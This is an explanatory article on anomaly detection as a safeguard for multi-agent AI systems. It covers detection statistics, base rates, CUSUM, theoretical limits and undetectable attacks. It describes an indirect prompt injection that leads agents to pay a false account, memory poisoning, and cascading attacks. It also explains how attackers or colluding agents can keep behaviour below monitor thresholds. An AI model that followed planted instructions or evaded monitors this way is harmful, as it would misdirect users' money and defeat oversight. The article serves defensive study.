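# Anomaly detection as a safeguard for users of multi-agent systems

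## What anomaly detection does in a multi-agent system

Anomaly detection looks for observations that depart from normal behaviour. A program keeps a description of what is normal, scores each new observation by its distance from that description, and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Banks use it on card payments, and network operators use it on traffic. In a multi-agent system, it is meant to catch a faulty or hijacked agent before that agent's errors reach users.

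An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts. Many recent agents are built around a language model. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in agent networks, describes them as language models embedded in systems with memory, planning and the ability to act in outside environments. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share an environment to do a task. Examples include cars that warn one another of ice, warehouse robots and teams of language-model agents. The user is the person on whose behalf the system acts, or anyone its actions can affect.

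These systems can harm users by giving them false information that they act on, such as a wrong visa rule. They can also spend a user's money or release a user's data without permission. When agents control machines, the harm can be physical. A car that brakes hard because of a forged warning endangers the driver behind it, who may never have agreed to rely on the system.

### A false payee

Suppose a travel-booking service runs four agents. A planner takes the user's request and divides up the work, a web reader looks up hotels, a payment agent holds the user's bank details, and a checker compares the finished booking with the plan. A user asks for three nights in Lisbon. The web reader opens a hotel page where an attacker has added a line of text, invisible in a browser, telling any AI system that deposits now go to a new account. The web reader copies the account number into its summary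 without noting where it came from. The planner writes the number into the payment order, and the payment agent sends the deposit to that account. The checker compares the payment with the order, finds that they match, and approves the booking.

Only the reader was a compromised agent, meaning one that an attacker has manipulated through its instructions, memory or tools. The other three worked as designed, but the error spread because each agent accepted the previous agent's output as correct. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same pattern in an example where one agent extracts the wrong customer number, and the next assumes it is valid and fetches the wrong person's account. Agents may even trust messages from their peers more than messages from outside the system. *When Child Inherits* (2026) points to earlier work in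 which models complied with malicious requests from peer agents but resisted the identical text as a direct attack.

The attack on the reader is a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the system (direct injection) or place it in outside content (indirect injection). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the source of that outside content as having no legitimate authority to direct the system. Injection works because developers join their own instructions and other people's data into one stretch of natural language, and no reliable mechanism keeps the two apart. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the user's conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and database records among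 the places where an attacker can plant text.

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a malicious entry into what the agents store, and the entry takes effect when a later task retrieves it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which a self-copying prompt spread between email assistants because each one automatically indexed its incoming mail and drew on that index when writing outgoing mail. Tool attacks use an agent's legitimate powers against the user. Nguyen and colleagues describe injections that lead an agent to download and run code even though the tools contain no flaw. Other injections they describe change which tools an agent picks while its final answer stays innocuous, so a filter on answers would miss them. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it is a better guide to which problems are possible than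 to which are common.

The success rate of such attacks varies a great deal with who wrote the planted text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8% when the models received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. But most of these instructions were crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Attacks that researchers design for a particular system succeed more often. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested six agents against an attacker who controlled some of the content but none of the agents. Injection through messages between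 agents had a success rate of 31%. Cascading injection, which turns one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system, had a success rate of 28%.

The false payee also has a close parallel in Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where customers' agents place orders with businesses' agents and make simulated payments. InfoQ (2025) reports that prompt injection led three of the tested models, including GPT-4o, to send every payment to the manipulative agent. Stronger models did much better, and *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as nearly immune to the same attacks. Yet in Microsoft Research's tests of larger networks of agents, even models like GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread through the network. The two results concern different models, so the comparison is loose, but it gives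 some reason to monitor the whole network as well as harden each agent.

### The detector's cycle

A detector for the travel team starts by recording behaviour. A trace is the record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Some detectors also record activations, the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The detector cannot use anything the record omits. For example, if the trace holds the reader's summary but not the page it summarised, the detector cannot determine where the account number came from.

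Next the detector needs a model of normal behaviour, which its developers usually derive from past traces or from a written description of each agent's role. It then compares the new trace with that model and computes an anomaly score, a number that says how far the behaviour lies from normal. In a very simple detector the score could be

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the new measurement, m the average of past measurements and s their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they usually scatter. Say the reader's summaries have averaged 120 words with a standard deviation of 20. A summary of 190 words scores (190 − 120) / 20 = 3.5. If the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, is 3, this summary sets it off. An attacker who fits the false account into 125 words scores 0.25 and gets through. A detector that counted how often the team had paid this account before would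 have a much better chance here, so the choice of what to measure can matter more than the formula. Working detectors combine many measurements, or leave the scoring to a neural network or to a language-model overseer, which is a language model that reads other agents' behaviour and judges it.

After an alarm about the booking, the detector still has to find the agent at fault. The suspicious act is the payment, but isolating the payment agent would leave the reader agent free to corrupt the next booking. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents the system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. The method first checks whether the final result violates the user's intent, then whether the fault traces back to a single agent or tool, and finally whether it arose from a chain of actions across several agents. The difficulty of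 tracing a fault depends on how the agents work together. When they act in a fixed order, the fault probably lies with the latest agent or the one before it. When a planner chooses a new order for each run, the detector has to reconstruct the path every time. Shared memory is harder still, because a false entry may do its damage many rounds later.

The last step is the response, in which the system can warn the user, block the action or isolate the agent by cutting off its messages and tools. Timing matters because an alarm that arrives after a bank transfer helps the investigation more than it helps the user. The detector may also need protection. He et al. assume that their overseer, itself a language model, remains uncompromised, which is a strong assumption because it reads the same messages as the agents it watches.

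### Where the idea comes from

The cycle is decades older than language models. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems drew on. It keeps a profile of each computer user's past behavior, compares every new log record with the relevant profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. About ten years later researchers applied the same reasoning to programs. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the requests that common Unix programs make to the operating system, and gave evidence that short sequences of these requests distinguish normal operation from abnormal. They collected the normal sequences partly by running each program in as many ordinary ways as they could, and partly by tracing it in live use.

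Proposals to monitor software agents appeared at about the same time. Klein and Dellarocas, in *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that every agent joining a system register a model of its correct behaviour. A shared service would use the model to work out how the agent could fail, and post "sentinels" to look for each failure, such as a late task or a circle of agents all waiting for one another. Kaminka and Tambe, in *What is Wrong With Us?*, addressed how to monitor and diagnose failures in whole teams. Li and Lam looked for malicious mobile agents (mobile agents are programs that travel between computers) by measuring their movements and how long they stayed on each machine. Hegde and Singh, in *Alert-BDI* (2013), had agents rate their peers against two thresholds, one for responsiveness and one for truthfulness. A peer above both counts as cooperative,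 and one that is truthful but unresponsive counts as suspicious. An untruthful peer is "malicious" if it is also unresponsive and "noxious" if it answers readily, because it is then actively spreading falsehoods. The compromised web reader would be noxious, provided its teammates could find out that the account number was false. *Alert-BDI* presents a design without experiments, so it remained unclear how well agents can judge truthfulness in practice.

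### Measuring a detector

Detectors differ in the data they learn from. A supervised detector learns from normal and abnormal cases that people have labelled. It can become good at detecting known attacks, but someone has to collect examples of them first. A one-class detector learns only from normal cases, which are easier to collect, but if the data includes an attack by mistake, the detector learns to treat it as normal. An unsupervised detector looks for outliers in unlabelled data. It needs the least preparation, but it detects attacks less reliably when they are common enough to form their own cluster.

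An invented example of 1,000 bookings, 50 of which would harm the user, can show how the usual measures are related.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful bookings | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless bookings | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, is 40 / 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is 95 / 950, or 10%. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40 / 135, or about 30%, and it drops further as harmful cases become rarer. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 950 of the 1,000 bookings correctly, compared with 895 for this detector, without catching any harmful ones.

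All these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful bookings score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful booking scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC makes detectors easy to compare, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including ones that stop half of all honest bookings. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, is closer to what matters to the user. A detector can have a high detection rate and barely lower the attack success rate if its alarms come too late or nobody acts on them.

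### Abnormal and harmful

The table of counts sorts bookings by harm, but an anomaly score measures distance from normal, and the two do not always coincide.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | The team pays a thief's account that it has never paid before | A small guesthouse asks for payment through a bank that is new to the team |
| Normal | A thief lists a fake hotel on the platform the team uses daily, at an ordinary price | The team pays a routine deposit to a hotel it knows |

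Anomaly detection works best in the top left cell. It raises a false alarm for the guesthouse and no alarm for the fake hotel.

Real cases include anomalies that aren't attacks on the user and violations that look normal. Hidden instructions to AI systems are abnormal on a web page, yet Khodayari and colleagues counted roughly 4,000 meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify bots, compared with about 1,500 that try to manipulate reputations. A detector that treated every such instruction as an attack on the user would often be wrong about the motive, even if ignoring the text were still the right response. Conversely, He and colleagues warn that a long chain of legitimate-looking actions can end in a violation without any single agent appearing malicious.

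"Normal" has two meanings in anomaly detection. Denning's profiles recorded what users usually did, while the models that Klein and Dellarocas asked agents to register described what agents were supposed to do. A rule about what agents are supposed to do, such as "pay only accounts that the hotel has confirmed by a separate channel", could stop a false payee on its first appearance, without any history. It would not stop a fake hotel, which would confirm its own account. Lowering the threshold would not help much against the fake hotel either, because if the recorded behaviour is the same as in an honest booking, any threshold low enough to stop the theft also stops the honest booking.

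## When an alarm can be believed

About seven in ten alarms in the booking example were false because harmless bookings outnumbered harmful ones 19 to 1. Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm, and shows how strong this effect can become.

### Precision and the base rate

Let b be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Of all runs, a share bD are harmful and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b)F are harmless and raise one anyway. Alarm precision is therefore

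precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

The calculation is often easier with odds. Before an alarm, the odds of harm are b to 1 − b. An alarm multiplies them by D/F, the ratio of the detector's two rates, so this ratio determines how informative the alarm is.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model overseer on coding agents and measured a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. An alarm from this overseer therefore multiplies the odds of harm by about 17.

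| Share of runs that are harmful | Alarm precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 8.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

The detector is the same in every row. Felicia and colleagues report the 60% figure, but it depends on an 8.1% rate of harm that reflects how they built their test set, not how often deployed agents do harm. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because 6 false alarms in 108 harmless runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.6% to 11.6%. That uncertainty alone could put the 60% figure anywhere from 42% to 76%.

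Axelsson (2000) made the classic version of this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are harmful. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm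 rates at least ten times too high for his scenario.

Axelsson's arithmetic is correct, but his inputs are open to dispute. He conceded that his base rate was subjective, that he had treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that someone using a stolen identity might leave traces in many more than ten records. He also wrote that proving detectors can't meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they can.

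For language-model agents, the base rate is even less certain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical actions by other models, assumes a base rate of 8%. It takes this figure from the rate of malicious user queries, which it describes as only the closest available proxy. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. At an 8% base rate, a monitor that detects exactly 75% of harmful cases can meet this standard with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8%. If one case in a thousand were harmful, the limit would be about 0.03%, so a claim that a detector is precise enough means little unless it includes the base rate.

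Precision can be poor even on test data with many harmful runs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were raised on safe runs across four combinations of dataset and monitor. False and correct alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would have removed many of both.

### Many checks in one run

So far each run has had one verdict, but a detector in a multi-agent system may check every agent in every round. If a harmless run goes through n checks and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

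1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

Checking eight agents in each of ten rounds takes 80 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per check would have to fall to about 0.064%, or one in 1,560.

Agents that read one another's messages are unlikely to produce independent alarms, though. One odd but harmless hotel page could make the reader's summary, the planner's order and the payment agent's request all look unusual, so false alarms would cluster in fewer runs. With 80 checks per run and a 1% false alarm rate per check, the share of harmless runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1%, if all the checks always agreed, to 80%, if no two false alarms ever fell in the same run. Finding the actual share requires counting whole runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk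 of a false alarm this way, as the probability that a monitor raises one at any step of a safe sequence.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the difference between false alarm rates per call and per run. One agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, and a detector read the second agent's activations before each of its replies. Raghav set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of harmless calls to the model. In runs where the agent never gave in, the detector scored a median of 23 calls. If false alarms were independent, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one. The observed share was lower, at 59%, because the alarms clustered in some runs, but a system that halted at any alarm would still have stopped most of the harmless runs. A threshold strict enough to interrupt only about one in twenty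 harmless runs caught 26% of the leaking runs before or at the leak, while the original threshold caught 82% of the leaking calls.

The trade-off between detecting harmful cases and avoiding false alarms is hard to see from AUROC alone. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected only 64.2% of harmful cases when false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless cases, and 74.2% when the limit was 10%.

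### What a mistake costs

There is no reason to set the threshold at a fixed false-alarm rate if the consequences of a mistake differ from one action to the next. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful action, and A the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that a correct alarm prevents the whole loss, and that the score implies a probability p of harm. Letting the action through costs pM on average, while raising an alarm costs (1 − p)A. The alarm is cheaper when

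p > A / (A + M).

The base rate enters through p. If a score is L times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds b / (1 − b) by L, and the condition becomes

L > ((1 − b) / b) × (A / M).

This threshold minimises expected loss. It rises when harm is rarer or false alarms do more damage, and falls when misses do more damage. More generally, no test misses fewer cases at the same false-alarm rate than one that compares L, the likelihood ratio, with a threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) recall this classic result in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. Anomaly scores used in practice usually measure only distance from normal, so they approximate L at best.

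The same calculation can be applied to the travel team, with invented costs and one harmful action in a thousand. A deposit sent to the wrong account costs the user €600. If the system responds to an alarm by asking the user to confirm the account, a false alarm costs perhaps €3 in time and irritation. The threshold is p = 3 / 603, or 0.5%, which corresponds to L of about 5. After an alarm from the detector with rates of 95.4% and 5.6%, the probability of harm is 1.7%, so asking is worthwhile even though more than 98% of the alarms are false. The detector reduces the expected cost per thousand payments from €600 to about €195.

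Suppose instead that the task is a search query, where manipulation wastes €1 of the user's time and a needless interruption costs €0.20. An alarm is then justified only if the probability of harm is above 16.7%, which requires an L of about 200. The same detector's L is far below that, and using it would raise the expected cost per thousand queries from €1 to about €11.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends as much on the response as on the action it flags. If an alarm cancelled the booking instead of asking the user, and a needless cancellation cost €50, the payment threshold would rise to 7.7% and the detector's alarms would no longer justify cancelling. The base-rate argument still needs qualifying, because an alarm that is nearly always wrong can be useful if the response costs little and the potential loss is large. The calculation assumes that the user still reads each request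 carefully after dozens of needless ones.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) applies the same argument to a monitor that inserts an uncertainty tag at steps in a model's reasoning that it considers wrong. A needless tag can spoil sound reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, this harm was large enough that acting on the alarms improved overall accuracy only if more than 56% of them were correct. The threshold was nearly 59% when the model actively rethought its work.

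### Accumulating evidence

Repeated checks produce more false alarms when each is judged alone, but they also give more chances to observe the same attack. Sequential detection adds up the evidence from successive steps, so several slightly odd messages can together raise an alarm that none would raise alone. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

CUSUM assumes that scores follow one probability distribution while an agent behaves normally and another once it is compromised. For each score x, the detector computes ℓ(x), the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On average ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. The detector keeps a running total W, starting at zero, and updates it at every step:

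Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long stretch of good behaviour from delaying a later alarm.

In this example, standardised scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 in normal operation and 1 after a compromise, so ℓ(x) is x − 0.5. An attacker compromises the web reader at step 3, and the threshold h is 4.

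| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Total W | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

No single score comes near 3, the threshold in the earlier word-count example, but the total passes 4 at step 7. A threshold of 2 would have raised the alarm at step 5, but it would also raise more false alarms in other runs. Xie and colleagues give a longer simulated example in which the average shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift after 60 more observations. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

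The theory puts a price on this trade-off. Let α be the permitted rate of false alarms per step, so that they occur on average once in 1/α steps. When α is small, the best achievable average delay is about

|ln α| / K,

where K is the average of ℓ after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). CUSUM reaches this limit if its model of both distributions is right and the observations are independent. In the example K is 0.5, so one false alarm per 1,000 steps means a delay of about 14 steps, and one per 10,000 means about 18. Reducing false alarms tenfold is cheap here, but reducing the signal is expensive for the defender. If the attacker halves the shift in the scores, K falls to a quarter of its value and the delay grows from 14 steps to about 55. The travel team may have finished the booking by then.

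Methods that accumulate evidence therefore suit slow drift better than a single irreversible act. Xie and colleagues note that the older method of judging each observation alone gives the best chance of an alarm at the moment of change. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found a similar pattern in agent runs. He compared a CUSUM detector, whose threshold he set from the highest scores of harmless runs, with a detector that had no memory. CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run lasted at most three steps after the failure began, and 40 points higher when it lasted nine or more. But in a set of runs from another research group, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of starting.

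Wrong assumptions about the distributions can also add delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tried to detect when a model starts to invent content. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words) at a 1% false-alarm rate. A CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped distributions took 41 tokens, and one that learned its statistic from data took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught. Agents' behaviour also depends on what they have just done, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each observation depends on the past instead of treating observations as independent.

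### A second check

The main reply to the base-rate argument is that an alarm can prompt a further check instead of serving as the final verdict. A fast detector can examine everything and send suspicious cases to a slower check, such as a stronger model or a person. This resembles medical screening, where a positive result leads to another test before anyone starts treatment. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related policy of waiting for further signals before acting on the first.

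Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and the first check is the detector that flags 95.4% of harmful runs and 5.6% of harmless ones. It flags about 95 harmful runs and 5,594 harmless ones. If a second check confirms 90% of the flagged harmful runs and wrongly confirms only 1% of the flagged harmless ones, about 86 harmful runs and 56 harmless ones remain. Precision rises from 1.7% to about 61%, and the expensive second check examines fewer than 6% of all runs. However, the number of missed harmful runs rises from about 5 to 14, because both checks must flag a harmful run. The second check can't recover runs that the first missed, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low and tolerate more false alarms there.

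Low precision at the first check can therefore be acceptable, but this result depends on the 1% figure holding for the harmless runs that the first check flagged. Those runs are the most likely to look suspicious to any reviewer. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of them, precision would be only about 3%. Two checks help most when they make different mistakes, which usually requires them to use different information.

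Measurements so far are less favourable than the calculation. Raghav halted an agent only when a second detector, which read the text of the same input, agreed with the first. At the same limit on interrupted harmless runs, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the first detector alone caught 10. Dubey simulated a lightweight monitor that escalated cases to a language-model judge, and assumed that the judge would detect 90% of failures with a 2% false-alarm rate. This arrangement achieved 82% of the detection of a judge that examined every step, with a small fraction of the calls. Dubey then measured a real judge, which detected 55% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. With those rates, the arrangement still saved calls, but the 82% fell to 43%. His results do give some support to the underlying idea, since the judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal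 but few in which the agent's information had been corrupted, while the monitor was good at detecting corrupted information.

The first check must also be limited to passing cases on for further review. Felicia and colleagues tested a combination of simple text rules and the language-model overseer in which the rules alone could classify a run as harmful. This combination raised false alarms on 44.4% of harmless runs, compared with 5.6% for the overseer alone.

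### Trusting alarms and trusting silence

Acting on an alarm requires enough precision for the response in question, which is the condition p > A / (A + M) again, with precision in the place of p. Silence needs a separate test. After no alarm, the probability of harm is

b(1 − D) / (b(1 − D) + (1 − b)(1 − F)).

When harm is rare, a run without an alarm is unlikely to be harmful, whatever the detector. If one run in a thousand is harmful, and the detector catches 95.4% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5.6% of safe runs, about 1 in 20,500 runs without an alarm is harmful. If the detector caught only 10% of attacks, the figure would still be about 1 in 1,050. With either detector, an operator could truthfully say that more than 99.9% of the runs without an alarm were safe, but in a million runs the stronger detector would miss 46 harmful ones and the weaker one 900. Axelsson noted the same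 effect in his scenario, where the absence of an alarm looked reassuring regardless of the detection rate.

How much the absence of an alarm can reassure a user therefore depends on the miss rate, 1 − D, for the attacks that users actually face. A detection rate from a test set is an average over the attacks its developers included. Attackers who find one that gets through have reason to use it more, which raises b and lowers D. Suppose 5% of the travel team's payments become harmful. If D is 95.4%, a payment without an alarm carries an expected loss of about €1.50, less than the €3 cost of asking the user. If D is 10% against the new attack, the expected loss is about €29, and the absence of an alarm no longer justifies skipping the question.

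A monitor whose warnings are almost always correct can still miss most violations. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested monitors designed to warn of rule violations in groups of agents before the deciding agent acted. It set the monitors' thresholds on neutral episodes and tested them on episodes where the agents faced incentives or pressure to break the rules. With GPT-6 Astra as the monitor, precision (the share of warnings that were correct) rounded to 100%, but only 1% of violations triggered a warning. An operator could have acted on any of Astra's warnings but would have learned almost nothing from the absence of one. Gemini 4 Argon had a precision of 81% and caught 66% of violations. The study's own method, CDA, had a precision of 99% and caught 81%.

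Both kinds of trust also require the rates to stay stable after deployment, but small changes can shift them. When Dubey moved a monitor calibrated on one language model to another model doing the same task, it raised false alarms on 75% of harmless runs and ranked cases barely better than chance. Recalibrating it on the new model restored its AUROC to 0.885. In Raghav's experiment, the model and task stayed the same, but the false-alarm rate still rose. The threshold was set to interrupt about 5% of harmless runs, based on the detector's training runs, and it interrupted 29% of new harmless runs. Felicia and colleagues' overseer had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% on one set of runs and 36.4% on another.

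Calibrating a detector afresh takes enough harmless runs to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases in one setting. A detector that raises no false alarms in 23 cases could still have a true rate of about 12%, so the study's procedure set no alarm threshold. Continuous recalibration avoids this shortage. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM detector that adjusts its threshold after every step, and sketches a proof that its long-run alarm rate settles at a chosen level as long as behaviour has not changed. But if the threshold is adjusted to live behaviour, there is no independent check to distinguish a harmless change from a gradual attack, and the detector may come to treat either as normal.

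## Harmful behaviour that looks normal: what the proofs say

Recalibration can correct a threshold that no longer fits, but it cannot help when harmful and harmless runs leave the same record. The fake hotel was an extreme case because paying it looked exactly like paying an honest one. Most attacks leave some trace, but probability theory limits how accurately any detector can use it to identify them.

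### A limit on every detector

Let P be the probability distribution of the records that normal runs produce, and Q the distribution for harmful runs. A detector, however complicated, divides all possible records into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. If R is the set that raises one, the detection rate D is Q(R) and the false-alarm rate F is P(R). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set of records can have. Therefore

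D − F = Q(R) − P(R) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no record could come from both. At 0, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the operator learns nothing from an alarm. At 0.16, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 21% of harmful runs. The inequality holds however the detector works, so a stronger overseer could not exceed this limit.

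The inequality also gives a minimum distance between harmful and harmless runs when an overseer's rates are known. The overseer that Felicia and colleagues tested flagged 95.4% of harmful runs and 5.6% of harmless ones, so the distance between the two in their test set must have been at least about 0.90, apart from sampling error.

Pinsker's inequality connects the distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which also determined the delay of the CUSUM detector:

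TV ≤ √(K / 2).

When steps are independent, their divergences add up. Suppose each step contributes 0.0005 nats, the unit of K when the logarithms are natural. For bell-shaped scores, that is a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations. In the word-count example, the reader's summaries would be 0.6 words longer on average.

| Steps | Total K | Cap on D − F | Best possible D − F for bell-shaped scores |
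|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 (no limit) | 0.89 |

Longer observation therefore helps a great deal, as long as the attacker keeps going and the detector can link all the steps to the same source. Recording more measurements can also help, because an extra measurement may increase the distance between P and Q and can never reduce it.

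### Agents that look normal one at a time

The detector can leave out the relation between agents. Suppose two hotels' pricing agents each post a high price on half of all days, at random. They normally choose independently, but when they collude, they always choose the same price.

| | Independent | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Both prices high | 25% | 50% |
| One high, one low | 50% | 0% |
| Both prices low | 25% | 50% |

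A user looking for a room finds a low price on 75% of days in the normal case, but on only 50% when the agents collude. Each agent posts a high price half the time in both cases. For a monitor that watches only one agent, the total variation distance between normal and colluding behaviour is exactly 0, and collecting more data would not help. The distance is 0.5 after a single day if the monitor sees both agents. Over ten days, an alarm that goes off if the prices match every day would catch every colluding pair and wrongly flag only one independent pair in 1,024.

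Real agents are harder to judge because they can act together for innocent reasons, as when both hotels raise their prices for the same festival. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs and 56 trios, and each extra check can raise a false alarm. Checking pairs may not be enough either, since three agents can coordinate while every pair among them looks independent.

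### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems using measurements, has a more exact account of what monitors miss. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled power grids and water networks as linear systems:

E ẋ = A x + B u,  y = C x + D u.

Here x is the state of the system, ẋ its rate of change, u the attack and y what the monitor measures. The capital letters, including D, now stand for fixed matrices. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the measurement at time t if the system starts in state x₀ under attack u. The attack is undetectable if, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂,

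y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

In words, an undisturbed system could have produced the same measurements. The attacker has such an attack available exactly when there are a number s, a vector g and a non-zero vector x with

(sE − A)x − Bg = 0 and Cx + Dg = 0,

where B and D include only the components the attacker controls. The vector x describes a hidden disturbance and g the input that sustains it. The second equation requires the two together to add nothing to the measurements. If s has a positive real part, the disturbance grows while the measurements stay normal.

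Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated an attack of this type on a model grid with three generators. The attacker disturbed two points in the network, and the monitor measured the angle and speed of the first generator. The other two generators became unstable, but the first ran as usual.

The failure occurred because there were too few separate paths, meaning paths that share no node, from the points of attack to the measurements. If a layout has as many separate paths as points of attack, almost every system with that layout is free of undetectable attacks, provided the monitor has the system's state at the start of the attack. With fewer paths, every system with that layout is vulnerable. In the model grid, all paths from the two points of attack ran through the same nodes near the first generator. Measuring the voltage angle elsewhere instead of the generator's speed provided two separate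 paths, though an attacker could still hide if the monitor didn't have the starting state.

A monitor that uses a model of how the system changes over time does much better than one that checks each moment in isolation. In a larger grid, an attacker could evade the simpler monitor by falsifying four measurements. The monitor that used the model could detect any number of falsified measurements, as long as one particular generator reading was trustworthy.

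Operators can expose an attacker who replays old recordings by injecting a test signal that the attacker doesn't know and checking that the system responds. But in a linear system, the signal adds the same amount to the measurements with or without an attack, so an attack that was undetectable without the signal remains undetectable. Random noise doesn't remove such attacks either, and it makes attacks easier to hide.

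These worst-case results assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. In Part II of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), the same three researchers designed monitors that find every detectable attack and showed that identifying the responsible components is computationally hard.

### How many links it takes to find the culprit

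Finding the responsible agent also takes more communication links. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) studies agents that agree on a number, such as a common speed, by repeatedly replacing their value with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' values. If the network has no defence, one agent that never changes its value can pull all the others to it.

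The conditions depend on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect some of the remaining agents from each other. They also differ between faulty agents, which fail without coordinating, and malicious agents, which may know the whole network and collude.

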